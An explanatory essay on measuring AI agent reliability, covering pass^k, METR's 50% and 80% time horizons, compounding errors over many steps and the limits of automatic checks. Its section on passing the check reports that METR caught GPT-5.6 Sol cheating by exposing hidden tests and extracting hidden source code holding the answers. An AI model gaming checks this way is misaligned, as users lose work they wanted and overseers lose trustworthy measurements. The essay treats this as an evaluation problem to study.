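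*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task and counted an attempt as correct only if every decision in it was right. GPT-6 Astra solved each task labelled "stop" either in all three attempts or in none, so its pass^3 equalled its pass@3. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 agents solved no task in all three attempts (a pass^3 of zero), and the best agent did so on 11% of these tasks. Agents tended to fail the same "divert" tasks repeatedly, so running such an agent again brings little benefit.

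Where results do vary, an agent's choice of tools may vary less than the values it passes to them. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests to agents that call software tools. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, agreement averaged 0.87 for which tools were called and in what order, but 0.69 for the values passed to them. A booking agent, for example, might reliably open the right form but sometimes enter the wrong date. Yagubyan proposes agreement on tools as a sign of reliability that needs no answer key, though an agent can make the same mistake every time and still score 1.

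Averages can also hide changes on individual tasks. If an update makes five tasks reliable and five others unreliable, average pass^k may not change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses paired statistical tests to compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change. The same method would suit reinforcement learning, where training on some problems can undo progress on others.

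Two or three runs per task can expose an unreliable agent, but showing that an agent is highly reliable takes many more. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure. For 99.9%, they need about 3,000.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons compare reliability across a longer series of models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has each agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success P to the human time t:

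$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h₅₀ × 4^(−1/β), so a smaller β makes it shorter relative to the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
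| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The values for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR tested the first three models on its older task suite and Mythos Preview on a newer one. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer suite, the results generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals, so comparing across suites is somewhat informative, though rough.

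METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, which is evidence that reliability has improved as capability grew. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about seven times as long as GPT-5's, and its 50% horizon is at least seven times as long. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, however, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so that pair alone would suggest that models were reaching harder tasks without becoming more dependable.

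However, the 80% horizon does not measure whether an agent can succeed repeatedly at the same task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks of a given length and always fails on the rest scores the same as one that succeeds on each task 80% of the time. METR also assumes that the curve is logistic, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that, under this assumption, a model that solves even one additional task is almost certain to continue the trend.

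METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the logistic curve would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5 and at most four minutes for Mythos Preview, which shows how fragile the number would be.

Even the 50% horizon is hard to measure for newer models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its newer suite. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review.

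### Why reinforcement learning cannot take all the credit

These horizons rose while laboratories were expanding reinforcement learning, but much else about the models also changed, as it did with the benchmark gains of 2026.

The timing is not a close match either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. Horizons had doubled roughly every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, but without any very large jump. This pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning contributing a steady share of the progress, or with something else causing the speed-up.

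A later case shows that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance in research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding concerns total training compute and doesn't show how the share used for reinforcement learning changed.

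Comparing checkpoints from one training run would isolate the effect of more training on reliability if the laboratory repeated each task many times and published pass^k.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

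| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On this calculation, raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% turns an agent that usually fails at a hundred-step task into one that usually completes it. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore greatly extend the time horizon.

The calculation breaks down when the agent can notice and repair its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance of success becomes

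$$P = [\,1-(1-p)(1-r)\,]^n$$

An agent that gets 90% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none. Both complete ten steps about 90% of the time. Recovering from errors seems to have mattered in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

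Recovery depends on the task as well as the model. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error message and try again, but an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account may be unable to recover the money. Errors can also be linked, as when an early misunderstanding spoils every later step. Similarly, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the k-th power of the single-run success rate only if repeated runs of a task are independent, and that they often aren't.

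METR's figures suggest that assuming a constant chance of error per unit of task length is too simple. Under that assumption, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model, but the ratios in the table run from 4.6 to 10.7. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty, so an agent fails some short ones and completes some long ones. The assumption greatly affects estimates at high reliability. With a constant error rate, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about four minutes instead of seven seconds.

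Compounding also affects training. GRPO learns from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. At 99.9% reliability per step, only 1.6% of groups on a one-step task are mixed in this way, compared with about 80% on a hundred-step task. Long tasks therefore expose rare errors that a filter removing easy problems would hide, although finding each error still takes a thousand steps on average. Because GRPO rewards or penalises an attempt as a whole, learning which step to change may also take many examples.

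### Passing the check and doing what was intended

All of these measures count a success when an automatic check accepts the result, but a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of such cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

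| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The same runs therefore give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Even the standard rule is biased, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

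METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, and it does not attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning in particular. But GRPO reinforces any attempt that earns the reward, so an exploit that the check misses during training becomes more likely, just as a sound solution would.

If a share c of the attempts that pass do so through an exploit, the true success rate is

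$$p_{\text{intended}} = p_{\text{check}}\,(1-c)$$

If a model has a measured success rate of 99% but 5% of its passes come from exploits, it does what the user wanted about 94% of the time. More compute could raise the measured rate towards 100% without reducing the share of passes that come from exploits, and could even increase that share. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because a model that uses the same exploit on every attempt has a perfect pass^k. Testers have to read the attempts or use a different check.

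Much real work has no dependable automatic check. In follow-up research, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

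OpenAI's internal figures show the same trend. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

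In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart as about four hours, somewhat above the figure in the table. Lower reliability on messy work probably explains part of the gap between the company figures and METR's. Another part comes from how people estimate task length, since experts who know their own code can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders METR times.

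METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because a reward requires a definition of success, and confirming the result may take months.
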